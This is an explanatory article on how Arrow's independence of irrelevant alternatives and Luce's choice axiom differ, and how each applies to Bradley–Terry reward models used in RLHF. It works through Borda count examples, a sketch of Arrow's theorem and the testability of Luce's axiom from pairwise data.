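# Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives and Luce's choice axiom in preference models

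## How can a reward model both assume and violate "independence of irrelevant alternatives"?

"Independence of irrelevant alternatives" (IIA) refers to several conditions in the theory of choice. Roughly, each requires that a comparison between two options should not depend on a third. The economist Kenneth Arrow introduced one in 1951, in a theorem about combining many people's preferences into a single ranking. The psychologist Duncan Luce introduced another later that decade, in a theory of choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Both now appear in research on reward models. Developers train a reward model on human comparisons to give each response to a prompt a single score, then tune a chatbot toward responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

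Two papers on RLHF seem to contradict each other about IIA. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) objects that current algorithms rest on models that "assume independence of irrelevant alternatives", while *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) objects that "RLHF is not Independent of Irrelevant Alternatives".

Both groups are right, because they use the same name for different conditions. Maura-Rivero and colleagues mean Arrow's IIA, which says that a group's ranking of *a* and *b* depends only on how each person ranks *a* against *b*. Xu and colleagues mean Luce's choice axiom, which says that the odds of choosing *a* over *b* are the same whatever other options are available.

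The two conditions are easy to confuse because the papers explain them informally in nearly the same way. Xu and colleagues explain theirs as the idea that introducing a third option should not alter preferences between the original two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues explain theirs as the idea that the presence or absence of a third option should not affect the relative ranking of two others. The formal definitions concern different objects, and understanding the difference takes some vocabulary from each field.

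### Rankings, profiles and aggregation rules

Arrow's condition comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. It works with rankings, which order the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. Rankings contain no information about how strong a preference is, so someone who slightly prefers *a* to *b* can have the same ranking as someone who detests *b*.

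A profile lists every person's ranking of the same options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses a profile in which one person ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. An aggregation rule is a function that takes any profile and returns one group ranking, or one set of scores from which a ranking follows. Three options can be ranked in 13 ways if ties are allowed, so three people can produce 2,197 profiles, and a rule has to return an answer for each.

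All 2,197 profiles have the same people and options, and differ only in the preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes each profile as giving preferences that these people could have had about these options. Arrow's condition compares what a rule returns at one profile with what it returns at another, so it is a condition on the rule, and a single result is not enough to check it.

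To apply this to language models, Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat all possible responses to a prompt as the options, the people who supply comparisons as the population, and training as the rule. This is an idealization, because no annotator (a person who labels data for training) ranks every possible response to a prompt. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that real feedback covers a sparse set of comparisons from a small subset of evaluators, and that the reward model has to generalize to new responses, prompts and people. The idealization is still useful, since a rule that gives bad results with complete information about everyone's preferences is unlikely to do better with less.

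### Menus and choice probabilities

Luce's axiom can apply to a single person choosing from a menu, the set of options available on a given occasion. It allows that person to choose differently on different days. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, write *p*(*a*, *A*) for the probability that an agent chooses *a* from menu *A*. The choice probabilities are these numbers for every option on every menu.

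Suppose a diner offered soup or salad chooses soup 60% of the time. The odds of soup over salad, meaning the probability of soup divided by the probability of salad, are 3 to 2. The restaurant then adds a sandwich, and the diner now chooses the sandwich 50% of the time, soup 30% and salad 20%. The odds of soup over salad are still 3 to 2, as Luce's axiom requires. If the sandwich had mostly replaced salad, leaving soup at 45% and salad at 5%, the odds would have risen to 9 to 1, violating the axiom.

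Here the diner stays the same and the menu changes. In Arrow's setting the options stay the same and people's preferences change.

### Training a reward model and tuning a policy

Reward models are trained mostly on comparisons. A developer generates two responses to a prompt *x* and asks an annotator which is better. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert explains that developers use preferences where no answer can be verified as correct, giving the example of two chatbots' poems about a goldfish. Some interfaces let annotators say how much better one response is; an early one for Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale. But Lambert says that in practice almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" for one response and "rejected" for the other.

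The reward model *r* then has to give scores that would make these labels likely. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, note, sits under most reward models used to train chatbots. It sets the log-odds that *a* beats *b* equal to the score of *a* minus the score of *b*. Written as a probability,

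P(*a* beats *b*) = σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)).

Only the difference between the scores matters. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Training minimizes the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labels it has seen. With *y*⁺ for the chosen response and *y*⁻ for the rejected one, Halpern and colleagues write it as

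Loss(*r*) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)))),

with the sum running over all the labels. A label costs 0.69 if the two responses have equal scores. It costs 0.31 if the chosen response is one point ahead, and 1.31 if it is one point behind. So each label pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and labels that conflict pull against each other until they balance. If 100 annotators compare only *a* and *b*, and 60 choose *a*, the loss is smallest when σ of the gap equals 0.6, which puts *a* ahead by log(60/40), or about 0.41.

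A reward model's scores predict choices in a way that satisfies Luce's axiom, but fitting those scores to labels can violate Arrow's IIA. On a menu of any size, the usual extension of Bradley–Terry gives each option a probability proportional to e raised to its score. The odds of *a* over *b* are then e^(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), which doesn't depend on any third response, so Luce's axiom holds whatever the labels were. During training, however, each response gets a single score fitted to all the comparisons that include it. If annotators change their minds about *a* against *c*, the score of *a* can change, and so can the gap between *a* and *b*, even though nobody has changed their mind about *a* against *b*. Arrow's IIA forbids a group ranking to change in that way.

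The scores matter because of what developers do with them next. They tune the language model, which in this role goes by the name of the policy, to produce responses with high scores, subject to a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. The objective in Halpern and colleagues is to maximize the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where π is the tuned policy, π_base is the starting model, KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets how hard the tuning pushes. If tuning fully succeeds, the probability of each response becomes proportional to its old probability times exp(β*r*). For the two responses above, with a gap of 0.41, a β of 1 multiplies the odds of producing *a* rather than *b* by 1.5. A β of 10 multiplies them by about 58. A modest majority among annotators can thus become near-certainty in the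 chatbot, and an error in the scores that looks small before tuning may not stay small.

### Two readings of "60% prefer *a* to *b*"

The calculation that turned 60 labels out of 100 into a gap of 0.41 used only the count. There are two quite different explanations for why 40 annotators chose the other response, and the calculation does not distinguish between them.

One possibility is that every annotator chooses noisily. They all share the view that response *a* is slightly better, and each picks it with probability 0.6. Any one of them, asked the same question on ten separate days, would pick *a* about six times. Halpern and colleagues say that fitting one reward to everyone implicitly takes this view, treating annotators as interchangeable and conflicting labels as noisy observations of a common truth.

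The other is that the population is divided. Sixty people always prefer *a*, and forty always prefer *b*. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) puts both cases in one formula. Each annotator has their own probability of preferring an option, and the population figure is the average of these probabilities. When every individual probability is 0 or 1, the average is the share of people who prefer the option.

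Collecting more labels of the usual kind does not distinguish the cases. With *m* labels from randomly drawn annotators, the variance of the estimated share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m* in both cases. For a share of 60%, the standard error is about five percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with ten thousand, but the developer still would not know what the 60% is a share of.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way labels determine the average preference for a pair but not how much of the disagreement is lasting, however they are analyzed. Asking the same annotators twice provides the missing information. If 60% of labels favor one response, two labels from different people disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), whether everyone is a noisy chooser or the population is divided between fixed preferences. Two labels from the same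 person also disagree 48% of the time if everyone is a noisy chooser, but never if the population is divided. The difference between the two disagreement rates measures the lasting part of the split. The proof assumes that a person's second answer is independent of the first, given that person's tastes. Annotators who remember and repeat their first answer would look more settled than they are.

In a forced choice, an annotator who has no preference still has to pick an option, so some responses may be random. By Saravanan and colleagues' bounds, if annotators choose *a* 60% of the time, as many as 80% of their responses could be coin flips, with the remaining 20% all favoring *a*.

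Real annotators presumably differ from one another and also judge with some noise. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, model them that way: each annotator has their own scores for the responses, each judgment includes random noise, and the pooled figure is an average over annotators. If half the annotators choose *a* 90% of the time and the other half choose it 30% of the time, the pooled figure is 60% again. The problem also arises outside reward modeling. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, visitors vote between the answers of two language models. Bakshi and colleagues say that differences between voters cannot be separated from what happens within a single vote using the site's data.

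Luce's axiom applies to the noisy chooser, where the 60% is a probability, and constrains how that probability can change when the menu changes. Arrow's IIA applies to the divided population. It restricts how a rule may combine conflicting rankings, with each person's ranking taken as fixed. If everyone were the same noisy chooser, there would be one underlying ranking to estimate and no conflict to resolve.

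The match is not exact, though, because Luce's axiom can also be applied to the choices of a whole population, as Xu and colleagues do. Their choice probabilities are the chances that a randomly sampled individual picks each option, and each individual picks their favorite, apart from ties. They show that the population obeys the axiom if each person's liking for an option is a base value shared by everyone plus a personal deviation, drawn independently for every option from one particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. A population with some other pattern of tastes may well violate it. So a claim that "human preferences" satisfy or violate Luce's axiom can be about how one person's choices vary or about how tastes differ across a population.

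A developer should average away the 40% if it is noise. But if it is a lasting minority, averaging overrides people who will go on disagreeing, and Saravanan and colleagues suggest personalizing the model instead. The logistic loss gives the same score gap in both cases.

| | Arrow's IIA | Luce's choice axiom |
|---|---|---|
| Object it constrains | An aggregation rule | Choice probabilities |
| What varies | The profile: how people rank other options | The menu: which other options are on offer |
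| What stays fixed | The people, the options, and each person's ranking of *a* against *b* | The chooser, or the population treated as one chooser |
| What must not change | The group's ranking of *a* and *b* | The odds of choosing *a* over *b* |
| Natural reading of "60% prefer *a* to *b*" | A divided population | A noisy chooser |

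## What does Arrow's condition require?

Formally, Arrow's IIA is a requirement on any two profiles of the same options: if every person ranks *a* against *b* the same way in both, the rule must do so too. In symbols, let *P*|{*a*, *b*} stand for the profile *P* after striking every option except *a* and *b* from everyone's ranking. A rule *f* satisfies the condition if, for every pair of options and every two profiles *P* and *P′*,

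*P*|{*a*, *b*} = *P′*|{*a*, *b*} implies *f*(*P*)|{*a*, *b*} = *f*(*P′*)|{*a*, *b*}.

For example, suppose three people rank three options, and then the second person has a change of mind about *a* and *c*:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First profile | *a b c* | *b c a* | *c a b* |
| Second profile | *a b c* | *b a c* | *c a b* |

Nobody has changed their mind about *a* against *b*, or about *b* against *c*, so a rule that satisfies Arrow's IIA must keep its ranking within each of those pairs and may change only its ranking of *a* against *c*. Single changes of this kind are enough to test the whole condition. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) cite a theorem by John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn that a rule satisfies Arrow's IIA exactly when one person's swap of two neighboring options can change the group's ranking of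 only those two options.

The condition doesn't specify which of *a* and *b* the rule must rank higher. A rule that always ranked the options alphabetically, regardless of anyone's preferences, would satisfy it.

Some economists doubted that a rule should have to be consistent across profiles. Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, we have "a new world and a new order", and no reason to expect the new order to resemble the old one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow considered many profiles because people look for a rule before they know what everyone's preferences will be. That explains why a rule needs an answer for every profile, but it takes a separate argument to show that the answers should match pair by pair.

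### The Borda count violates it

The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, gives an option one point from each person for every option that person ranks below it. The group ranking follows the totals. (Some authors award one point more for every place, which leaves the order unchanged.)

In the first profile above, all three options tie with three points each. In the second, *a* gets four points, *b* three and *c* two, so *a* now ranks above *b*. Arrow's IIA forbids this because nobody changed how they rank *a* against *b*.

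The order can also reverse outright. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example that works out as follows with 100 people:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 45 people rank | *a c b* | *a b c* |
| 55 people rank | *b a c* | *b a c* |
| Points for *a* | 145 | 145 |
| Points for *b* | 110 | 155 |
| Points for *c* | 45 | 0 |
| Group ranking | *a b c* | *b a c* |

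Throughout, 55 people prefer *b* to *a* and 45 prefer *a* to *b*. The only change is that 45 people moved *c* from second place to last, and this puts *b* ahead of *a*.

The reason is easier to see if we convert the points into averages. An option's Borda score is its points divided by the number of people and by the number of rival options. This equals the share of people who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals in the comparison set. For *a*, the score is the average of 45% (against *b*) and 100% (against *c*), or 72.5%, both before and after the change. For *b*, the score starts as the average of 55% against *a* and 55% against *c*, or 55%. After the change, everyone prefers *b* to *c*, so *b*'s score rises to 77.5%. Because the score averages an option's results against all its rivals, a better result against *c* can move *b* ahead of *a*.

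### Majority voting satisfies it but can cycle

Pairwise majority voting ranks *a* above *b* if more people prefer *a* to *b* than *b* to *a*. It satisfies Arrow's IIA because this comparison depends only on how each person ranks *a* against *b*.

However, the pairwise results may not form a ranking. In the first three-person profile, *a* beats *b* by two to one, *b* beats *c* by two to one, and *c* beats *a* by two to one. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, and it occurs even though each person's ranking is coherent. After the second person changes their mind, *a* beats *c*, and the majority ranking is *a b c*. The results for the other two pairs stay the same, as the condition requires.

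A cycle makes the final choice depend on the order of the contests. Suppose a committee facing the first profile holds preliminary votes on *a* against *b* and on *b* against *c*. The winners are *a* and *b*, and *a* wins the final. If the preliminaries are instead *a* against *c* and *b* against *c*, the winners are *c* and *b*, and *b* wins the final. Arrow later defended requiring a proper ranking by arguing that it makes the choice independent of the path taken to it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the economist Charles Plott with developing this idea.

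In political elections, cycles that leave no overall winner seem to be rare. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (Holliday, 2025) cites a collection of more than 300 single-winner American elections with ranked ballots and at least three candidates. Holliday knows of only two in which no candidate beat every other head to head. This count would miss a cycle among the losing candidates. Parties and ideology also give voters' rankings in these elections much common structure, so the count is little evidence of how often cycles arise among, for example, a hundred versions of a paragraph.

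### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions:

- It returns an answer for every possible profile.
- The answer is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers *a* to *b*, the group ranking puts *a* above *b*.
- No person is a dictator, meaning someone whose strict preferences the group ranking follows at every profile.
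- It satisfies Arrow's IIA.

Giving up any one of the last four makes it possible to keep the rest. Majority voting fails only the requirement to return a ranking every time. Copying one person's ranking fails only the ban on dictators, and the alphabetical rule fails only the unanimity condition. The Borda count, like most real voting systems, fails only Arrow's IIA. Maskin calls the conditions on profiles, unanimity and dictators so undemanding that virtually every rule in use satisfies them, whereas very few satisfy Arrow's IIA. In practice, then, the theorem mostly shows how much that one condition excludes.

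Arrow's IIA excludes so many rules because, as the proof shows, it allows power over one pair of options to spread to every other pair. Suppose some group of people gets its way on *a* over *b* even when everyone else prefers *b*. Consider any profile in which the members of this group rank the options *a b c*, while everyone else puts *b* above both *a* and *c*. The rule must put *a* above *b* because the group gets its way, and *b* above *c* because everyone agrees. Since the result must be a ranking, *a* is also above *c*. But the people outside the group could have ranked *a* against *c* either way. By Arrow's IIA, the position of *b* cannot affect the ranking of *a* and *c*, so the group gets its way on *a* over *c* whatever everyone else prefers. Similar steps extend its power to all other pairs.

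The remaining step is to split the group into two parts and show that one of them has the same power. Suppose one part ranks the options *a b c*, the other *c a b*, and everyone outside the group *b c a*, the pattern that produced the majority cycle. Both parts prefer *a* to *b*, so the rule puts *a* above *b*. If it also puts *a* above *c*, the first part has prevailed against everyone else. If it doesn't, *c* is at least level with *a* and therefore above *b*, so the second part has prevailed against everyone else. Either way, a smaller group has power over one pair, and so over every pair. The unanimity condition gives this power to all the people together, and repeating the split from there eventually leaves a single person, who is a dictator.

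### What the condition discards

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Arrow was content with this because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. His IIA also prevents a rule from estimating strength of feeling from where people place the other options.

Maskin argues that such estimates are reasonable. Suppose a person values three options at 10, 6 and 0, and an observer does not initially know which option has which value. If the person ranks *c* between *a* and *b*, the gap between *a* and *b* is 10. If *c* is below both, the gap is 4, and if *c* is above both, it is 6. The same reasoning works for other values, as long as the observer starts with no information that distinguishes the options. On average, *a* and *b* are further apart when *c* lies between them.

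In the example with 100 people, this means the 45 who first ranked the options *a c b* probably preferred *a* to *b* more strongly then than after they moved *c* to the bottom. The Borda count responds to this difference. Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, under which the group's ranking of *a* and *b* has to stay the same only if each person keeps both their own ranking of the two and the number of options between them. The Borda count is the only rule that meets this condition along with several others that nearly all familiar rules meet.

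But the estimate can be badly wrong. If one person ranks *a* first and *b* last with three other options in between, *a* gains four points on *b*. If three people each rank *b* immediately above *a*, *b* gains only three points on *a*. The one person therefore outweighs the other three, and may have placed the other options between *a* and *b* for that purpose. Holliday and Pacuit give a case like this and conclude that the Borda count wrongly puts *a* ahead.

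Holliday and Pacuit also reject Arrow's IIA, but because of cycles. In the first three-person profile, each option comes first once, second once and last once, so the majority preferences form a perfect cycle. A rule that treats all people alike and all options alike must declare a three-way tie. Nobody ranks *a* and *b* differently in the second profile, so Arrow's IIA requires them to tie there too, even though that profile has no cycle and two of the three people prefer *a* to *b*. Holliday and Pacuit would let a rule withdraw its judgment that *a* beats *b* when a cycle appears or grows stronger, but never reverse it while everyone's ranking of the pair stays the same.

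This argument seems to me harder to resist than Maskin's, because it needs no assumptions about what people feel.

Both arguments, though, imply that a rule is not defective just because it violates Arrow's IIA. Whether it is defective depends on which violations occur and what causes them.

### Adding or removing an option

People often explain Arrow's IIA by saying that adding a third candidate must not change the order of the first two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues' phrase about the "presence or absence" of a third option is an explanation of this kind. Strictly, it describes a different condition, because in Arrow's framework the set of options never changes. Holliday and Pacuit define both versions:

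- Fixed-candidate IIA: if two profiles have the same options, and everyone ranks *a* against *b* the same way in both, the rule ranks *a* against *b* the same way in both.
- Variable-candidate IIA: the same requirement, except that the two profiles need only have *a* and *b* in common. Their other options may differ.

The variable version implies the fixed one, since it covers every pair of profiles that the fixed version covers and more. The reverse does not hold. For example, a rule that copies Ann's ranking when there are three options and Bob's when there are four satisfies fixed-candidate IIA, because with the number of options held fixed, the group's ranking of *a* and *b* depends only on how one person ranks them. But if Ann and Bob disagree about *a* and *b*, adding a fourth option reverses the group's order.

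Arrow's theorem holds for both versions, but its conclusion differs. Under the fixed version, each set of three or more options has a dictator, who may be Ann for one set and Bob for another. Under the variable version, a given group of people has the same dictator whatever the options are.

The popular explanation is equivalent to the variable version. If removing an option never changes the order of the others, we can remove every option except *a* and *b*, one at a time, without changing their order. This leaves a two-option contest, whose result can depend only on how people rank *a* against *b*.

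The Borda count fails this version as well. Suppose three people prefer *a* to *b* and two prefer *b* to *a*, so *a* wins three points to two. Now add *c*, which the first three rank last (*a b c*) and the other two rank in the middle (*b c a*). The totals become six for *a*, seven for *b* and two for *c*, so *b* wins. Holliday and Pacuit count *c* as a spoiler, a losing candidate whose entry changes the winner.

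Maskin, by contrast, describes the Borda count as free of spoilers. The disagreement comes from the two versions of the framework. Maskin keeps the options fixed and represents a candidate who doesn't run as one whom everybody ranks last. He defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the result by moving from last place to first on some ballots. Under the Borda count, each such move lowers the scores of *a* and *b* by one point, so it can never change their order. In the five-person example, *c* changes the result from second place, which Maskin's definition doesn't cover.

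### Full ballots and reduced ballots

If an option drops out after people have submitted their rankings, there are two ways to score the remaining options. Global Borda keeps the scores from the full ballots and skips the missing option. Local Borda removes the option from every ballot and recalculates the scores.

Holliday and Pacuit discuss an example of Arrow's in which the methods disagree. Two people rank four options *a b c d*, and a third ranks them *c d a b*. Then *b* drops out.

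| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on the full ballots | 7 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Points on the reduced ballots | 4 | – | 4 | 1 |

Global Borda chooses *a*, while local Borda produces a tie between *a* and *c*. All three people prefer *a* to *b*, but two of them ranked *b* between *a* and *c*, which gave *a* an extra point over *c* on each of their ballots. The local recount removes both points.

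Holliday and Pacuit prove that, for rules that never produce cycles, the global and local methods agree in every case exactly when the rule satisfies variable-candidate IIA. Under global Borda, deleting *b* from the finished list of scores cannot change the order of *a* and *c*, because no one recalculates the scores. But those scores still depend on how people ranked *b*. Someone who tests a rule only by deleting options from a finished list will therefore never find a violation, even if the rule violates Arrow's IIA.

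### How far real elections deviate

A rule violates Arrow's IIA if it fails at a single pair of profiles, however unusual. Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, instead measure how badly a rule fails on a given set of ballots. They remove one candidate, recount the ballots, and count the swaps between neighbors needed to turn the remaining candidates' old order into their new one. They repeat this for each candidate, divide the total number of swaps by the largest possible total, and subtract the result from 1. A score of 1 means that no removal changed the order of the remaining candidates, and 0 means that every removal completely reversed it.

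They applied the measure to 1,070 Scottish local elections. In a five-candidate contest in Renfrewshire in 2022, the Borda count scored 0.93. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, scored 0.80, and the single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, scored 0.73. With five candidates, the largest possible total is 30 swaps, so these scores correspond to two, six and eight swaps. Across all the elections, the Borda count had the highest score more often than any of the four other rules they tested. It also did best on ballots simulated with a version of the Bradley–Terry model.

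So the standard example of a rule that violates Arrow's IIA was the most stable of the five. The comparison did not include pairwise majority methods, and the scores measure how large the changes were rather than how many elections had any. The measure tests only the removal of candidates, with voters' rankings held fixed, so it is most relevant to the variable-candidate version of IIA. Many Scottish voters rank only a few candidates, and most of the contests had six to nine candidates, far fewer than the possible responses to a prompt.

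## What does Luce's choice axiom require, and how does Bradley–Terry build it in?

Luce's axiom says that a chooser could work through a long menu in two steps and end up with the same probabilities. Let *A* be a menu, *B* a shorter menu made up of some of the options in *A*, and *a* an option on both. If *p*(*B*, *A*) is the probability that someone choosing from *A* picks one of the options in *B*, the axiom is

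*p*(*a*, *A*) = *p*(*a*, *B*) · *p*(*B*, *A*).

The right-hand side describes a chooser who first narrows *A* down to *B*, then picks *a* from *B* as though nothing else had been available.

Suppose an annotator choosing among three answers to a question picks *a* 60% of the time, *b* 30% and *c* 10%. If the developer withdraws *c*, Luce's axiom requires the annotator to pick *a* two-thirds of the time, which is 60% divided by the 90% chance of picking either *a* or *b*. The new probabilities are the original ones conditional on the choice not being *c*.

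According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Luce started from the observation that people often choose in stages. He accepted that the way people group the options in a complicated decision may affect their final choice, but argued that in a simple decision it should make no difference which smaller set of options they consider along the way.

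### From the axiom to scores

The axiom applies to *b* as well as to *a*. Dividing one equation by the other cancels *p*(*B*, *A*) and leaves

*p*(*a*, *A*) / *p*(*b*, *A*) = *p*(*a*, *B*) / *p*(*b*, *B*).

So the odds of *a* over *b* are the same on both menus. If *B* contains only *a* and *b*, the odds on any larger menu equal the odds in a direct comparison.

The converse also holds. If all the odds stay the same, going from *B* to *A* multiplies the probability of every option in *B* by the same factor. The probabilities on *B* sum to 1, so the factor is *p*(*B*, *A*), which gives the axiom.

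Scores follow if every option has at least some chance of being chosen. (Some versions of the theory allow zero probabilities.) Pick any option *z* as a yardstick and give it a score of 0. Give every other option a score equal to its log-odds against *z*:

*r*(*a*) = log [*p*(*a*, {*a*, *z*}) / *p*(*z*, {*a*, *z*})].

The odds of *a* over *z* are then e^*r*(*a*) on every menu that contains both. On a menu with *a*, *b* and *z*, the odds of *a* over *b* must be e^*r*(*a*) divided by e^*r*(*b*), and they must stay the same on menus without *z*. Since the probabilities on any menu sum to 1,

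*p*(*a*, *A*) = e^*r*(*a*) / Σ e^*r*(*b*),

where the sum runs over every option *b* in *A*. Luce proved that choice probabilities have this form exactly when they satisfy the axiom and are never zero, a result that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call fundamental in the theory of random choice. Economists know the formula as the multinomial logit model, and machine learning researchers know it as the softmax function. A different yardstick would only add the same constant to every score.

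With *c* as the yardstick, the scores in the example are log 6 = 1.79 for *a*, log 3 = 1.10 for *b*, and 0 for *c*. They determine the choice probabilities on every menu:

| Menu | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| *a*, *b* | 66.7% | 33.3% | – |
| *b*, *c* | – | 75% | 25% |
| *a*, *c* | 85.7% | – | 14.3% |

On a menu of two, the formula becomes e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*)), which equals σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is older than the axiom. Ernst Zermelo proposed it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton and colleagues collect many other derivations, several of which don't involve a menu of three. One finds the pairwise probabilities that assume as little as possible (maximum entropy) while still giving each competitor the number of wins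 it actually had. A developer can therefore have good reasons to use Bradley–Terry for pairs without holding any view about longer menus.

### Fixed utility plus noise

The same formula follows from a theory of how people choose. The psychologist Louis Thurstone suggested in 1927 that each option makes an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, and that a person picks the option with the strongest impression. In the simplest version, each impression is a fixed utility plus random noise. Thurstone assumed the noise was normally distributed. Eric Holman and Anthony Marley later found that if the noise is independent for each option and follows the Gumbel distribution instead, for which the probability of a value below *x* is exp(−e^(−*x*)), the choices satisfy Luce's axiom exactly.

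The short proof in Yellott (1977), *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, turns the choice into a race. If *Y* is a random waiting time from the exponential distribution with mean 1, then −log *Y* has the Gumbel distribution. So the person picks the option with the largest *r*(*a*) − log *Y*ₐ, which is also the one with the smallest *Y*ₐ / e^*r*(*a*). That quantity is the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random, on average e^*r*(*a*) times an hour. The chance that a particular alarm rings first is its rate divided by the total rate, which is Luce's formula.

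In the example, the three alarms have rates of 6, 3 and 1 an hour, so the alarm for *a* rings first 60% of the time. Unplugging the alarm for *c* doesn't affect which of the other two rings first, so the odds of *a* over *b* stay at 2 to 1.

There are some arguments for the Gumbel distribution besides convenience. Hamilton and colleagues describe one from 1967, which treats an impression as the result of many small stimuli. If the impression is their average, the noise is approximately normal. If it is their maximum, the noise is approximately Gumbel for many common distributions of the stimuli. Yellott offers another. Someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should presumably be just as likely to end up with coffee if there are ten identical servings of each. Among models with independent noise of the same shape for every option, only the Gumbel version guarantees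 this. (Duplicating only the coffee is a different matter, and causes the best-known trouble for the axiom.)

For one person, the noise is anything that makes their judgment vary, such as a lapse of attention, and it is drawn anew on each occasion. For a population, it can be the personal deviations from shared values that Xu and colleagues assume. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) point out that Bradley–Terry holds for pairs if the difference between a person's deviations for two responses follows the logistic distribution, and that putting the randomness in the individual judgment instead gives the same model.

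The shape of the noise is not the most demanding assumption here. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) gives a method that learns from comparisons without knowing the noise distribution.

Independence across options is harder to accept, at least for a population. It implies that an annotator who likes one terse answer more than most people do is no more likely than anyone else to like a second one. That might be true of differences caused by lapses of attention, but tastes generally carry over between similar answers.

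### Rankings and longer menus

The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favorite from the whole menu, then a favorite from what is left, and so on. For three options,

P(*a*, then *b*, then *c*) = [e^*r*(*a*) / (e^*r*(*a*) + e^*r*(*b*) + e^*r*(*c*))] · [e^*r*(*b*) / (e^*r*(*b*) + e^*r*(*c*))].

In the example, the ranking *a b c* has probability 60% × 75%, or 45%. The other rankings with *a* above *b* are *a c b*, at 15%, and *c a b*, at 6.7%. The three sum to 66.7%, which equals the Bradley–Terry probability for *a* against *b*.

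This agreement matters in practice because developers sometimes ask annotators to rank several responses and, as Halpern and colleagues note, often convert the rankings into pairwise labels. Under Plackett–Luce, these labels have the same probabilities as direct comparisons, although labels from the same ranking are not independent of one another. Without the axiom, the probabilities may differ, and Ragain and Ugander (2019) point out in *Choosing to Rank* that choices from larger sets no longer reduce to pairwise comparisons. They used models without the axiom to fit rankings of sushi, election candidates, racing drivers and search results, and these models predicted new rankings better than Plackett–Luce did. The improvement came in the lower places, as the models predicted first places about equally well.

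### What pairwise data can and cannot test

Luce's axiom relates choices from a menu to choices from a shorter one. If the data contain only menus of two, the only shorter menus have a single option, which the person is certain to choose, so the axiom places no restriction on the data. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, call it "vacuous for binary choice". However many pairwise comparisons a developer collects, *a* and *b* appear together on only one menu.

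Pairwise data can test one consequence of the axiom. On any single menu, the odds of *a* over *c* equal the odds of *a* over *b* times the odds of *b* over *c*, simply by arithmetic. If the odds also stay the same from menu to menu, this must hold when the three figures come from three separate comparisons:

odds(*a* over *c*) = odds(*a* over *b*) × odds(*b* over *c*).

This is the product rule, which in the example gives 6 = 2 × 3. Equivalently, log-odds add along a chain, so the log-odds of *a* against *b* and of *b* against *c* determine those of *a* against *c*. Pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 obey the product rule if and only if they fit the Bradley–Terry model.

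The rule is restrictive. Ten responses form 45 pairs, and in principle each pair could have any probability, but Bradley–Terry has to reproduce all 45 probabilities from nine independent score differences. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock–paper–scissors as a case where the model must fail, because no scores can put each option above the next all the way round a cycle.

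Smaller failures are hard to detect. Suppose *a* beats *b* 75% of the time and *b* beats *c* 75% of the time. The product rule gives odds of 3 × 3 = 9, so *a* should beat *c* 90% of the time. The figure is about 91% with Thurstone's normal noise and 87.5% with exponential noise, which Yellott also considers. Telling 90% from 91% would take roughly 3,000 comparisons of *a* with *c*, even if both 75% figures were known exactly.

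To test Luce's formula, the data must also contain a cycle of comparisons, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm discuss "star" designs, in which people compare each option only with the same reference option. These comparisons never form a cycle, so Luce's formula fits the data perfectly whatever people choose.

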